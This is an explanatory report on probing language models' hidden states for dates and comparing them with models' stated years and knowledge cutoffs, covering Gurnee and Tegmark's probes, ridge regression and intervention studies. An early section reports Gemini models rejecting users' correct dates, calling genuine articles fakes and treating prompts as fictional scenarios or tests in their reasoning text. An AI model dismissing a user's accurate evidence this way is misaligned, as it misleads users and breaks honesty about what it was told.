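# Internal representations of time in language models compared with what the models say about their own recency

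## What it means to read a model's sense of time

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. That writing stops at some date, but people use the model for months or years afterwards. Information about time appears in the model's statements, such as its answers to questions about what year it is or where its knowledge ends. It also appears in the model's hidden states, which are the vectors of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) at each of its layers. Researchers have methods for reading dates from hidden states, and those dates may not match the model's statements.

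Deployed models sometimes get the year badly wrong. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 through early access. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025". When he gave it articles and images from that year, it called them fakes and listed the details that supposedly gave them away. The dispute ended when he noticed he had left the search tool off. Karpathy suspected that his early version had an outdated system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the user's first message), so the episode on its own could be a configuration fault.

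In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported behavior that an outdated prompt does not explain. Her system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the reasoning text, which the model writes before its answer, placed that date in the future and described her newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". The edits it returned showed no sign of this. In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* described the same behavior. The reasoning text treated search results from 2026 as satire or a test, although the final answers were nearly always reasonable. These are reports from individual users, and the reasoning text that Blair quotes is a summary, but the reports agree with one another and with an earlier complaint on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*.

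Missing data, the obvious explanation, does not account for every case. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) cites a September 2025 post by the software developer Simon Willison about Nano Banana, Google's image model. The model's output placed December 2024 in the future, although Google's documentation listed its knowledge cutoff as June 2025.

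### Five dates that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer trains a model on text that ends in December 2023, and in October 2026 a user asks it about the Apollo 11 moon landing. Five dates are relevant to that exchange, and each has its own correct value.

| Quantity | What it means | Correct answer for the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | When something in the world happened | July 1969 |
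| Data cutoff | The date of the latest material in the training data | December 2023 |
| Effective cutoff | The date after which measured knowledge falls away | June 2023 |
| Exposure recency | How late in training the model met an item | The last day of training, for one page on the landing |
| Current year | The year in which the user is asking | 2026 |

The effective cutoff here is half a year earlier than the data cutoff because people had not yet written much about the autumn of 2023 when the developer gathered the text. Real developers acknowledge such gaps. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gives a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of January 2025, and a later version of its model page still separates the two. Both are vendor's cutoffs, meaning dates that the developer publishes. Finding an effective cutoff in the strict sense requires testing the model's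 knowledge period by period.

Exposure recency depends on the training schedule, which need not follow the calendar. If a developer shuffles the training text, a page about 1969 can appear on the last day of training and a news story from November 2023 on the first. Some developers train in stages, which fixes part of the order. OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained first on a large general web corpus and then on a smaller curated mix. A page about ancient Rome in the second stage is more recent in exposure than a 2022 news story in the first.

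Unlike the other four, the current year can at most be guessed from the training data. Developers release models some months after the data end, and people use them for a good while after that, so 2025 would be a sensible guess for the invented model. A model that answers 2023 has guessed poorly, in effect giving its data cutoff instead of the current year.

This report uses separate terms for what a model says about these dates. The stated cutoff is the date it gives when asked where its knowledge ends, the stated year is its answer about the current year, and a prompted date is a date the prompt tells it to treat as today. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn against relying on published cutoffs at all. Developers mean different things by the term. Some count only the main training text, not the user preference data they collect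 later. Mistral publishes no explicit cutoff for its models.

Stated cutoffs are even less reliable. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gives October 2023 as its cutoff, which matches OpenAI's documentation. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Biden met Xi in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. They then added a system prompt that put the cutoff in November 2023, and the model gave the correct date, 15 November. This may not be knowledge from after October, since the press had already discussed a November visit and the model could have guessed the day. But one line of instruction changed the answer without changing the model, so the first reply was a poor measure of what the model could produce.

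### Four readouts and the access they need

A readout is any procedure that extracts an answer from a model. The most familiar is the model's own statement, which any user can get by asking what year it is. The reasoning text in the Gemini reports is also this kind of readout, because the model generates it like any other output and it does not show the hidden states directly.

Multiple-choice questions also need only a chat window. The researcher fixes the options in advance, say PyeongChang and Beijing as host of the latest Winter Olympics, and records which one the model picks. PyeongChang implies a current year between 2018 and 2021. Van Adrichem and colleagues draw this inference from an open-ended version of the question, though in their tests factual questions did not recover the current year cleanly. Fixed options reduce vague replies, but with two options, a model that knows nothing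 is right half the time by chance.

Before a model outputs a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities hold more information than the output token alone. Van Adrichem and colleagues give models fragments such as "In 1960 there" and compare the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The tense-implied year is the first year at which the present and future forms are more probable than the past forms. Measuring it requires either the model's weights (the numbers set in training) or a commercial interface that returns the probabilities. Some interfaces return them only for a few top tokens, and others don't return them at all.

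A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled examples to predict a quantity from hidden states. In practice, getting those hidden states requires running the model's weights on a machine the researcher controls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their frontier models on their own servers and send users text, so only their own staff could probe these models. Nobody outside Google can check what Gemini 3's hidden states represented while it disputed the year with Karpathy. Most published probing work uses open-weight models, which anyone can download, so applying its findings to the closed models in these anecdotes is an extrapolation.

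### How a linear probe works

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) uses the standard method on Meta's Llama-2 models and the smaller Pythia family. One of its datasets lists 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, each labeled with the year of death.

They first ran every name through the model and saved the hidden state at the name's last token in each layer. A hidden state in Llama-2 holds 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version. For a single layer, the saved states of n people form the n rows of a matrix A, which has one column for each number in the hidden state. The death years form a column Y.

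The probe consists of a column of weights W, one for each number in the hidden state, and its prediction is the weighted sum AW. Ridge regression picks the W that makes

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible. The first term adds up the squared errors in the predicted years. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Setting the derivative to zero gives (AᵀA + λI)W = AᵀY, and solving for W gives

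W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

AᵀA shows how the numbers in the hidden state vary together, AᵀY shows how each varies with the date, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

A small example shows what λ does. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, +1 for a person who died in 1950 and −1 for a person who died in 1850, and Y holds the death years relative to 1900, +50 and −50. Then AᵀA is 2 and AᵀY is 100. With λ at zero, the weight is 50 and the probe gets both dates exactly right. With λ at 2, the weight drops to 25 and the predictions move towards 1900, to 1925 and 1875. The penalty only adds error here because the two examples have no noise. With thousands of weights and noisy data, a probe without a penalty fits chance patterns in the training names, and a little shrinkage usually improves its predictions for new ones. Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ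 by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each candidate value by how well a probe predicts each training example when fitted to the others.

Finally, the researchers test the probe on names they did not use to fit it. This step is necessary because a probe with 8,192 weights could easily memorise the names it was fitted on.

The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true dates that the probe's predictions account for. It equals one minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from guessing the average date every time. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the average scores below 0.

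R² is easy to misread because it depends on how widely the dates are spread. If death years were spread evenly over three thousand years, an R² of 0.75 would mean a typical error of about 430 years. For headlines spread evenly from 2010 to 2020, the same R² would mean an error of about a year and a half. Comparing R² across datasets is therefore a poor way to tell which dates a model represents more precisely, and R² cannot be compared directly with a figure such as "the model named the right year 60 per cent of the time".

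A high R² on held-out names shows that a linear formula can extract the date from the hidden state. Gurnee and Tegmark caution that it does not show that the model uses the date. To find that out, researchers have to interfere with the computation.

In ablation, researchers remove a direction or a component from the model's computation, for instance by setting its contribution to zero, and check whether the behaviour changes. If a model still produces the right verb tense without the supposed date direction, it was probably not relying on that direction alone.

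An interchange intervention replaces information in a model's hidden state instead of removing it, as ablation does. The researcher runs two prompts, say "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there", and copies part of the hidden state from the second run into the matching place in the first. If the most likely next word then changes from "was" to "will", the copied part carries information about the year that the model uses to predict the next word.

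### Where a stated date comes from

What a model says about its own date has at least three sources, which can conflict. The earliest is pre-training, the long phase in which the model learns to predict web pages, books and other text. The present year in this text depends on when it was written, such as 2012 for one page and 2019 for another, and the model learns to continue each page accordingly. Pre-training therefore doesn't require the model to settle on one answer to what year it is.

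Fine-tuning is a second phase of training, in which the developer trains the model on example conversations that teach it to answer questions. These conversations also contain years. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that shifting those years also shifts the year the model states.

A model can also get the date from its system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the Claude website and mobile apps give the model the current date at the start of every conversation, but updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which programmers use to call the model directly. The same model can therefore be given the date in the app but not in a programmer's script. Developers also use the prompt to supply other facts. Willison noticed that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025, because the model would otherwise deny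 it. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026.

A line in the prompt giving the date changes what the model says in that conversation, but not its weights. Blair's case suggests that the line may not even change everything the model writes, since the prompted date shaped the edits while the reasoning text disputed it. Search results do not guarantee a correct year either. Mint's *Google's AI overview says 2026 is next year. Elon Musk reacts* showed that in January 2026 Google's AI Overview, which is built on a search engine, was still telling users "The current year is 2025".

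### What a fair comparison requires

A researcher who claims that a model's hidden states encode a more accurate date than its statements give has to take both readings from the same model, at the same stage of training. For example, the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark probed were base models, which have only been pre-trained. Comparing those probe results with the answers of a fine-tuned chat version would mix the effect of the readout method with that of fine-tuning.

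The two readings must also concern the same quantity. A model whose hidden states place thousands of deaths in roughly the right century may still give the wrong current year. These results don't contradict each other, because event dates and the current year are different facts that the model learns in different ways.

The probe and the model's statements must also be scored on the same items. If the probe has to date every headline in a set while the model may decline the hard ones, the model's statements will look more accurate than they are. Refusals and evasions are common enough to affect the count. In several experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, models gave a year in answer to only six to nine of ten questions about the current year.

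The probe has an advantage over the model because it is fitted to thousands of correct answers, and through them to the human calendar, whereas the model usually has to produce a date without any examples. If the probe is more accurate, part of the difference may come from those labels. Researchers can narrow the gap by putting worked examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on the same labels.

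A probe cannot be trained to read a data cutoff from a single model, because a probe learns from labels that differ from item to item and each model has only one cutoff. Pooling many models with different cutoffs would supply the variation, but separately trained models do not share a coordinate system, so probe weights that fit one model's hidden states are meaningless for another's. No published study appears to have decoded a model's data cutoff with a probe and compared it with the cutoff the model states.

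## Decoding the dates of people, works and headlines from hidden states

Researchers decoding dates from hidden states have most often studied event dates, such as the year a person died, a film came out or a newspaper ran a headline. Gurnee and Tegmark established this approach in 2023 with the ridge probes described above. Later studies have reused their data, disputed their interpretation, or studied written years such as "1987" instead of names.

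### Three datasets and their scores

The 37,539 historical figures cover about three thousand years, with at most 350 people from any decade. Gurnee and Tegmark selected for fame, which they measured crudely by the index number of each person's Wikidata entry.

Another dataset holds 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. Many titles are generic, so each comes with its creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It". Each creator's works all go into either the probe's training set or its test set. Otherwise the probe could learn when Queen was active from one song and use that to date another.

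The last dataset has 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. To get headlines about events with a clear date, the researchers kept only those from the first ten pages of the print edition and the desks that cover current affairs and obituaries. They also dropped any headline with a question mark.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" fitted a separate probe at every layer of three sizes of Llama-2 and six sizes of Pythia. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, probably because it was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. The table gives the Llama-2 scores from the layer 60 per cent of the way through each model.

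| Model | R², deaths of historical figures | R², songs, films and books | R², headlines | Typical headline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 | 1.9 years |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 | 1.7 years |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 | 1.5 years |

Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 units, which can pick up curved relationships that a linear probe's weighted sum misses. Its largest gain on any of the three time datasets was 0.014, and on the 7B model's headlines it scored 0.467, well below the linear probe. The linear probe therefore recovered nearly all the date information that either probe could find.

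### From R² to years

The last column of the table comes from a short calculation, which assumes that the headlines are spread evenly over ten years. Dates spread evenly over L years have a standard deviation of L/√12, so for a decade it is 10/3.46, or about 2.89 years. This is the typical error from guessing the middle of the decade every time. Since R² is one minus the ratio of the squared errors, the probe's typical error is

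(L/√12) × √(1 − R²).

For the 70B model, the root-mean-square error is 2.89 × √(1 − 0.746), or about 1.46 years. This measure gives large errors extra weight. If the errors follow a bell curve, about half the predicted headline dates would be within a year of the true date.

That is far too coarse to place a cutoff to the month. A typical error of one month would require an R² of about 0.9992 on the same headlines. Averaging the predictions for many headlines from one month would shrink the error, provided the errors were not all in the same direction. But this would date the headlines more accurately without revealing the model's cutoff.

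If these dates are also spread evenly, the 70B model's R² of 0.885 on songs, films and books means a typical error of nearly seven years, because the works cover seventy years instead of ten.

The assumption fails for historical figures, since about four fifths of them died after 1150. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, measured the error directly, and found that half of the predicted death years were within 95 years of the true ones.

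### What the robustness checks rule out

A probe can score well even if the model doesn't represent the order of dates. Suppose the hidden states carried a separate yes-or-no feature for each century, with nothing to show that the twelfth comes before the thirteenth. The probe could set each feature's weight to the midpoint of its century, such as 1150 for the twelfth. It would then place everyone in the middle of the right century, but it would have learned the order of the centuries from its training labels.

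To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed a century of historical figures, a decade of works or a year of headlines from the probe's training set, then asked the probe to date the missing items. A probe that relied on a separate feature for each period would have learned no weight for the missing one. They scored each prediction by its proximity error, the share of items whose predicted dates fall closer to the true date than the item's own prediction does. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the 70B model, the error rose from 0.115 to 0.119 for figures, from 0.105 to 0.122 for works and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. These increases are small enough to rule out a fully separate feature for each period, but Gurnee and Tegmark concede that overlapping features that cross decade boundaries could still produce them.

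Barenholtz held out longer spans of time, dividing the figures into five periods with roughly equal numbers of people and leaving out each in turn. For Llama-2-7B, R² over all the held-out predictions was 0.19, compared with 0.78 for a random split. The errors were largest in the earliest and latest periods, with a median of 509 years for deaths up to 1150 and 337 years for deaths from 1815 on. For the three middle periods the median error was between 97 and 133 years, close to the 101 years of the random split. The probe could interpolate between periods it had been trained on but could not extrapolate beyond them. This matters for recency because a model's cutoff and the current year both lie at the late end of the timeline.

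The probe might also be combining separate date directions for different kinds of entry, such as one for films and another for books. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by holding out one kind at a time. The 70B model's error did not change for historical figures, but it rose from 0.144 to 0.219 for headlines and from 0.159 to 0.271 for works. The probe still ordered the works well, so its main error seems to be placing a whole group too early or too late. The evidence for a shared direction is therefore strong for people but weaker for the other datasets.

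To limit memorisation by the probe, the researchers reduced the hidden states to their principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. This cut the number of probe weights by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. As they added components, the predicted order of the items improved much faster than R². So chronological order is among the stronger patterns in the hidden states, and a probe doesn't need thousands of weights to find it. Converting that order into calendar years takes many more weights, and the probe has to learn the conversion from the labels.

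Finally, they changed the text before each name. Asking for a book's release date before naming it made almost no difference, so the model computes this information whether or not anyone asks for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than the researchers expected, and writing the name in capitals also lowered them. A probe fitted on bare names may therefore do worse in the middle of a long conversation. For headlines, accuracy improved when the probe read the hidden state at a full stop added to the end, where the model seems to summarize the sentence.

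### Does the model use the date?

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the date by looking for individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. One such neuron, in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, has a correlation of 0.77 with the works' release dates.

They then set this neuron to a series of fixed values while the model completed sentences of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19". They tested one famous song, one film and one book, and for all three, changing the neuron's value was enough to change the predicted next digit, and with it the decade.

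They also set the neuron to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten places where its next-token prediction worsened most. Only two of the ten are digits of a year, such as the 7 in "1958–19". Most of the others are names of songs and albums. For another time neuron, in layer 18, none of the ten is a year. That neuron's largest effect came after the words "was released in June 1993 as the fourth single from the album", where the probability of the correct token fell to about a tenth of its original value. These neurons matter to some predictions, but they may represent something closer to "pop music of the early nineties" than a date. A list of the ten worst cases also does not show the average effect.

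*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) provides stronger evidence, using the same datasets and the same 7B model. Its method looks for a path through the hidden states, possibly curved, along which the date changes. Moving a hidden state along that path changes the years the model gives for famous songs, films and books, so Llama-2 evidently uses some information about when a work appeared.

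### Word associations as a rival explanation

One headline in the New York Times dataset reads "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj". A probe could date it even if the model had no internal timeline, because the probe could learn from other headlines that the words "socially distanced" point to 2020.

To measure how well such associations predict dates, Barenholtz replaced Llama-2's hidden states with static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence, computed from how often words appear near one another. He averaged the vectors for the words in each historical figure's name and fitted the same kind of ridge probe, on the same split between training and test names. Depending on the set of embeddings, R² for the year of death was between 0.42 and 0.57, compared with 0.78 for Llama-2-7B. The words in a name like Blanche of Castile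 therefore carry a good deal of information about when the person lived, even without a network to process them.

Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish two people with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried embeddings with one vector for each Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to that article and from the articles linked with it. For the 63 per cent of figures with such a vector, R² was 0.80, against 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on the same people, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison favours the static vectors because each is already tied to one person, whereas Llama-2 has to identify the person from the name, and because they come from Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. It still shows that fixed associations are enough to reach Llama-2's score, so the score alone is not evidence of anything richer.

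The death-year probe mainly identifies a person's era, and most of its apparent precision about years comes from the labels. Knowing only each person's century would be enough to guess death years with an R² that rounds to 1.00. Llama-2-7B outperforms the word vectors almost entirely by choosing the right century. Among people who died in the same century, its predictions correlate at only 0.12 with the true years. When Barenholtz removed from the hidden states everything that a person's century could predict, which was less than 4 per cent of their variation, R² fell to 0.01 or below.

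That conclusion may not hold for the other datasets, because Barenholtz did not test works or headlines, and his largest model was the 7B version. Sorting by century cannot explain the headline result, since all the headlines fall within eleven calendar years. But headlines are full of names and phrases that are used only briefly, so a baseline built on word associations should do well on them. Until someone runs that baseline, the headline results fit both interpretations.

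A language model can still use an internal timeline that arises from word statistics. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) finds that word embeddings, text-embedding models and large language models all represent historical time along a curved line, and derives such shapes from the statistics of language. It also holds that models use this geometry to compute their outputs. Experiments that change hidden states provide evidence about whether a model uses its timeline, which static embeddings cannot provide.

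Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, recovered chronological order without training a probe. They used text-embedding models, which return one vector per document and are available to anyone through a commercial interface. They made a time axis by adding up the differences between the vectors of a few early documents and a few late ones. They then ranked the documents by how closely their vectors pointed along this axis.

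With three pairs of State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, the model voyage-lite-01 reached a Kendall's τ of 0.79. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of items in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so the model ordered about nine pairs in ten correctly. OpenAI's older ada-002 reached 0.59, or about eight in ten.

Feuerstein and colleagues also tested the method on daily news from May 2020 to October 2025. It again worked between the documents that defined the axis and failed beyond them. They conclude that the axis follows changes in subject matter over a particular stretch of events rather than representing time in general. Topical drift, jargon and changing grammar could all contribute. The order held when the researchers masked years, events and people's names, though they call that result preliminary.

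### Years written as digits

The name "Cleopatra" contains no year, so a probe that dates her from it cannot simply be reading digits. If the prompt includes a written year, the probe could be reading the date from those digits.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether a model's representation of a year depends on the number being used as a date. They had located a small part of the hidden state that carries the year in prompts such as "In 1960 there", and they replaced it with the matching part from prompts where a four-digit number was not a date. In early layers, this swap had the predicted effect more than 90 per cent of the time, but a swap from "In summary there" did not work. These early layers therefore use the representation for any number that looks like a year, whatever its role in the sentence.

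*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) identifies directions in the hidden states that predict the birth year a model will give for a person. Shifting a hidden state along these directions changes the answer. The shifts also had large side effects, which suggests that some of the directions represent numbers in a certain range rather than birth years specifically. These side effects were smaller relative to the main effect in the largest model tested, so larger models may better separate birth years from other numbers.

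Tokenisation also complicates the interpretation of probe scores. A model's tokeniser splits text into tokens before the model processes it, and Google's Gemma 3 tokeniser splits 2034 into four separate digits. A probe on the last token then reads the hidden state at the 4. If the model has not yet combined the digits there, a low score may result from the splitting rather than from the lack of an ordered representation of years.

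Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separately measured how badly a tokeniser breaks up dates and how well a linear probe can read calendar values from hidden states. The first score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a year or month name is split, when separators disappear and when the number of tokens grows. The second is the probe's R² on the hidden states of written dates between 1990 and 2024. The researchers compared both scores with accuracy on 15,000 questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa.

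In Hausa and Arabic, accuracy on date arithmetic dropped steeply as dates became more fragmented, with correlations across models of −0.97 and −0.89, compared with only −0.17 in English. The probe score correlated with overall accuracy at 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but at 0.10 in Hausa. In a regression over 285,000 answers from 19 models, fragmentation was likewise the stronger predictor in the two languages with less training text, and the orderly layout of dates was the stronger predictor in the other three.

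A weak date probe in Hausa may therefore reflect the tokeniser more than the model's grasp of time. Bhatia and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational and that two languages are few to generalise from. Thirty-five years are also few data points for a probe with thousands of weights. Since the answer is written in the prompt, a good score means that the model arranges years in order, not that it knows what happened in any of them.

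### A reference year near the present

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to a sense of the present. They asked twelve models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, to rate how similar two years are on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model made a million ratings, covering every pair of years from 1525 to 2524.

Their hypothesis comes from psychology. People notice the difference between 10 and 20 more readily than the difference between 500 and 510, a regularity known as the Weber–Fechner law. If a model measures time from some reference year R, recent years should seem far apart and remote years should run together. For two years i and j on the same side of R, the proposed distance is

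d = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |.

If the reference year R is 2025, the years 2005 and 2015 are 20 and 10 years away from it, and the logarithmic distance between them is log 2, or 0.69. The years 1815 and 1825 are 210 and 200 years away, and the distance between them is 0.05. The ten-year gap closer to R is therefore about fourteen times as large on this measure. For years on opposite sides of R, the distance is the sum of the two logarithms instead of their difference.

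Li and colleagues compared the reference-year formula with two others. One treats years as plain numbers and compares their logarithms, and the other counts how many digits must change to turn one year into the other. For GPT-4o, the reference-year formula explained the ratings best, with an R² of 0.54 against 0.45 for plain numbers and 0.40 for digit changes. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.58, 0.49 and 0.44. The reference-year formula came first in six of the twelve models in the published results, although Li and colleagues say it did so in most. Plain numbers did better for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two small Llama models showed no pattern.

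Li and colleagues fixed the reference point R at 2025 in advance because they feared that fitting it would mix time with the other properties of a written year. The comparison therefore shows that a reference point at 2025 is often better than none, but not that 2025 is better than 2015.

The researchers separately estimated each model's reference year by finding the stretch of neighbouring years that the model rated as least alike. This gave 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for the largest Qwen2.5 model, 2012 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2010 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. If these were the models' estimates of the current year, Llama's would be fourteen years behind its release in 2024. The researchers say that other factors influence the figures.

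A control experiment raises another difficulty. When the prompt asked how similar two numbers were, instead of two years, plain numerical distance usually fitted the ratings best, as expected. For GPT-4o, however, the formula centred on 2025 again fitted best, even though the prompt did not mention time. Its R² was 0.65, higher than when the prompt asked about years. Perhaps GPT-4o treats any number in this range as a year, as the early layers studied by van Adrichem and colleagues seem to do.

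Li and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of the ten open-weight models during the rating task to predict each kind of distance. Early layers mostly carried plain numerical distance. In the larger models, distance from 2025 became easier to decode in later layers. Some neurons responded more strongly to "Year:" than to "Number:", and in several models these neurons' average activity was lowest near a particular year and rose on both sides of it.

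Results from text-embedding models suggest a less psychological explanation. The vectors that Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B produces for written years follow the same reference-year formula, with an R² of 0.64, even though the model isn't asked to make any judgments. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the training text. Little has been written that would distinguish 2140 from 2390, so their vectors are similar. On this account, the reference year is roughly where distinctive writing about years starts to become scarce. It would depend loosely on when the training data end, and it need not match the year a model takes to be the present.

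### Why event dates do not reveal the cutoff or the current year

A model trained on text up to the end of 2021 and one trained on text up to the end of 2024 could date headlines from 2010 to 2020 equally well. Their probe scores would then be the same, so a reader couldn't tell from the scores which model has the later cutoff.

Adding newer headlines would not settle the matter by itself, because a linear probe returns a number for any input. If a headline describes an event absent from the model's training data, the probe computes a date from whatever the familiar words contribute. This can work well. Feuerstein and colleagues report high correlations for all the models in their news experiment, even though one model they list for it, Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, came out in November 2023, before about two years of the news appeared. The dated documents used to define the axis supplied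 the direction of time, so the events themselves did not have to be in the models' training data.

Researchers could instead estimate a model's effective cutoff by finding the date after which a probe's errors begin to grow. This would be a reasonable method, although vocabulary that carries over from one year to the next would make the date harder to pinpoint. None of the studies above tried it.

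The current year is even harder to get from these probes, because it is not the event date of any person, work or headline. The probe that Gurnee and Tegmark trained on historical figures would return a year if applied to a model's hidden states for the word "today", but there would be no reason to take that as the year the model represents as the present. The probe was trained on the names of people who died by 2000, and probes of this kind are wrong by centuries when they have to extrapolate to the most recent period.

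## Asking and probing the same model about the same fact

To test directly whether a probe is more accurate than a model's own answers, researchers could ask a model for the birth years of a list of people, use a probe on the same model to predict those years, and score both the same way. No published study appears to have done this for birth years, release dates or any other event date. Studies of other facts, such as who wrote a book or how many mortgages in a county are in arrears, usually find that the probe is more accurate, but few measure how much of its advantage comes from the labels used to train it.

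### The closest evidence on years

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked three chat models for people's birth years, using ten wordings of the question, and also probed the models' hidden states for those years. Llama 3 8B gave the exact year for 66 to 72 per cent of people, Mistral 7B for 73 to 75 per cent, and Qwen2.5 7B for 33 to 41 per cent. The probes reached an R² above 0.8 on all three models.

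The experiment can't show whether Qwen's hidden states contain birth years that the model fails to state because, before fitting the probes, the researchers dropped everyone whose year the model got wrong. For the people who remained, the stated years were correct by design and would have scored an R² of 1, so the probe was less accurate than the model's answers.

Llama 3's stated answers depended on how the question was worded. Researchers asked it whether one person was born before another, using only people whose birth years it had stated correctly. It was right 76 per cent of the time with the best wording and 50 per cent (chance) with the worst.

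In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, seven directions in Llama-2-13B's hidden states predicted the birth years the model gave for 1,000 well-known people, with an R² of 0.91. This score doesn't measure whether those years were correct. Probes fitted to shuffled labels or random vectors failed.

Even a very accurate birth-year probe may be picking up information the model does not use. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes on Llama-2-7B to predict the true birth years of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The probe reached an R² of 0.93 without a penalty on large weights and 0.75 with a heavy penalty. Both figures come from the people used to fit the probes, so they overstate how well the probes would do on new names.

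The researchers then ran interchange interventions, which copied only the part of one person's hidden state along the probe's direction into another person's. They checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the first person's. With the unpenalised probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no swap. The penalised probe cut it to 7.1. A direction trained to change the output cut it to 6.4, although it was the worst of the three at decoding birth years, with an R² of 0.31.

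The reason lies in how the probe sets its weights. For each principal component of the hidden states, the weight is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n),

where c is the component's covariance with the birth year in the sample, σ² is its variance, n is the number of people and λ is the penalty. Suppose a component has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real connection with birth years, which the researchers scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Among 8,000 people, chance alone typically gives it a covariance of about 0.01/√8000, or 0.00011. Without a penalty, dividing by a variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of about 1.1. With λ at 10,000, the divisor rises to about 1.25 and the weight falls to about 0.0001. An unpenalised probe therefore leans on components that barely vary, and swapping them changes almost nothing in the output.

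### Hidden factual knowledge

The most thorough comparison of internal and stated knowledge is about names, not dates. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. They paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. They define knowledge as the share of these pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher.

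Some scoring methods used only the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer or the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal method was a linear probe that read the hidden state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. When asked to check the candidates, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all four wrong ones.

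The probe scored 40 per cent higher than the best output-based method on average across the three models. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers brought a much smaller practical gain, raising accuracy from 21.2 per cent, the score of the model's default answers, to 23.7 per cent. The probe had also been trained on 2,000 labelled answers to other questions of the same four kinds, whereas the output-based methods had no such training. The definition would need to change for dates, because it treats 1903 and 1950 as equally wrong birth years for someone born in 1902.

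### Estimating numbers

Economic statistics are more like dates, because an estimate can be nearly right. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, gave models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They compared each model's completion with the estimate from a ridge probe on the last token's hidden state. For US counties, they tested the probe on states whose labels were left out of its training data.

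They used rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates put the counties or firms in exactly the right order. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Statistic | Probe | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
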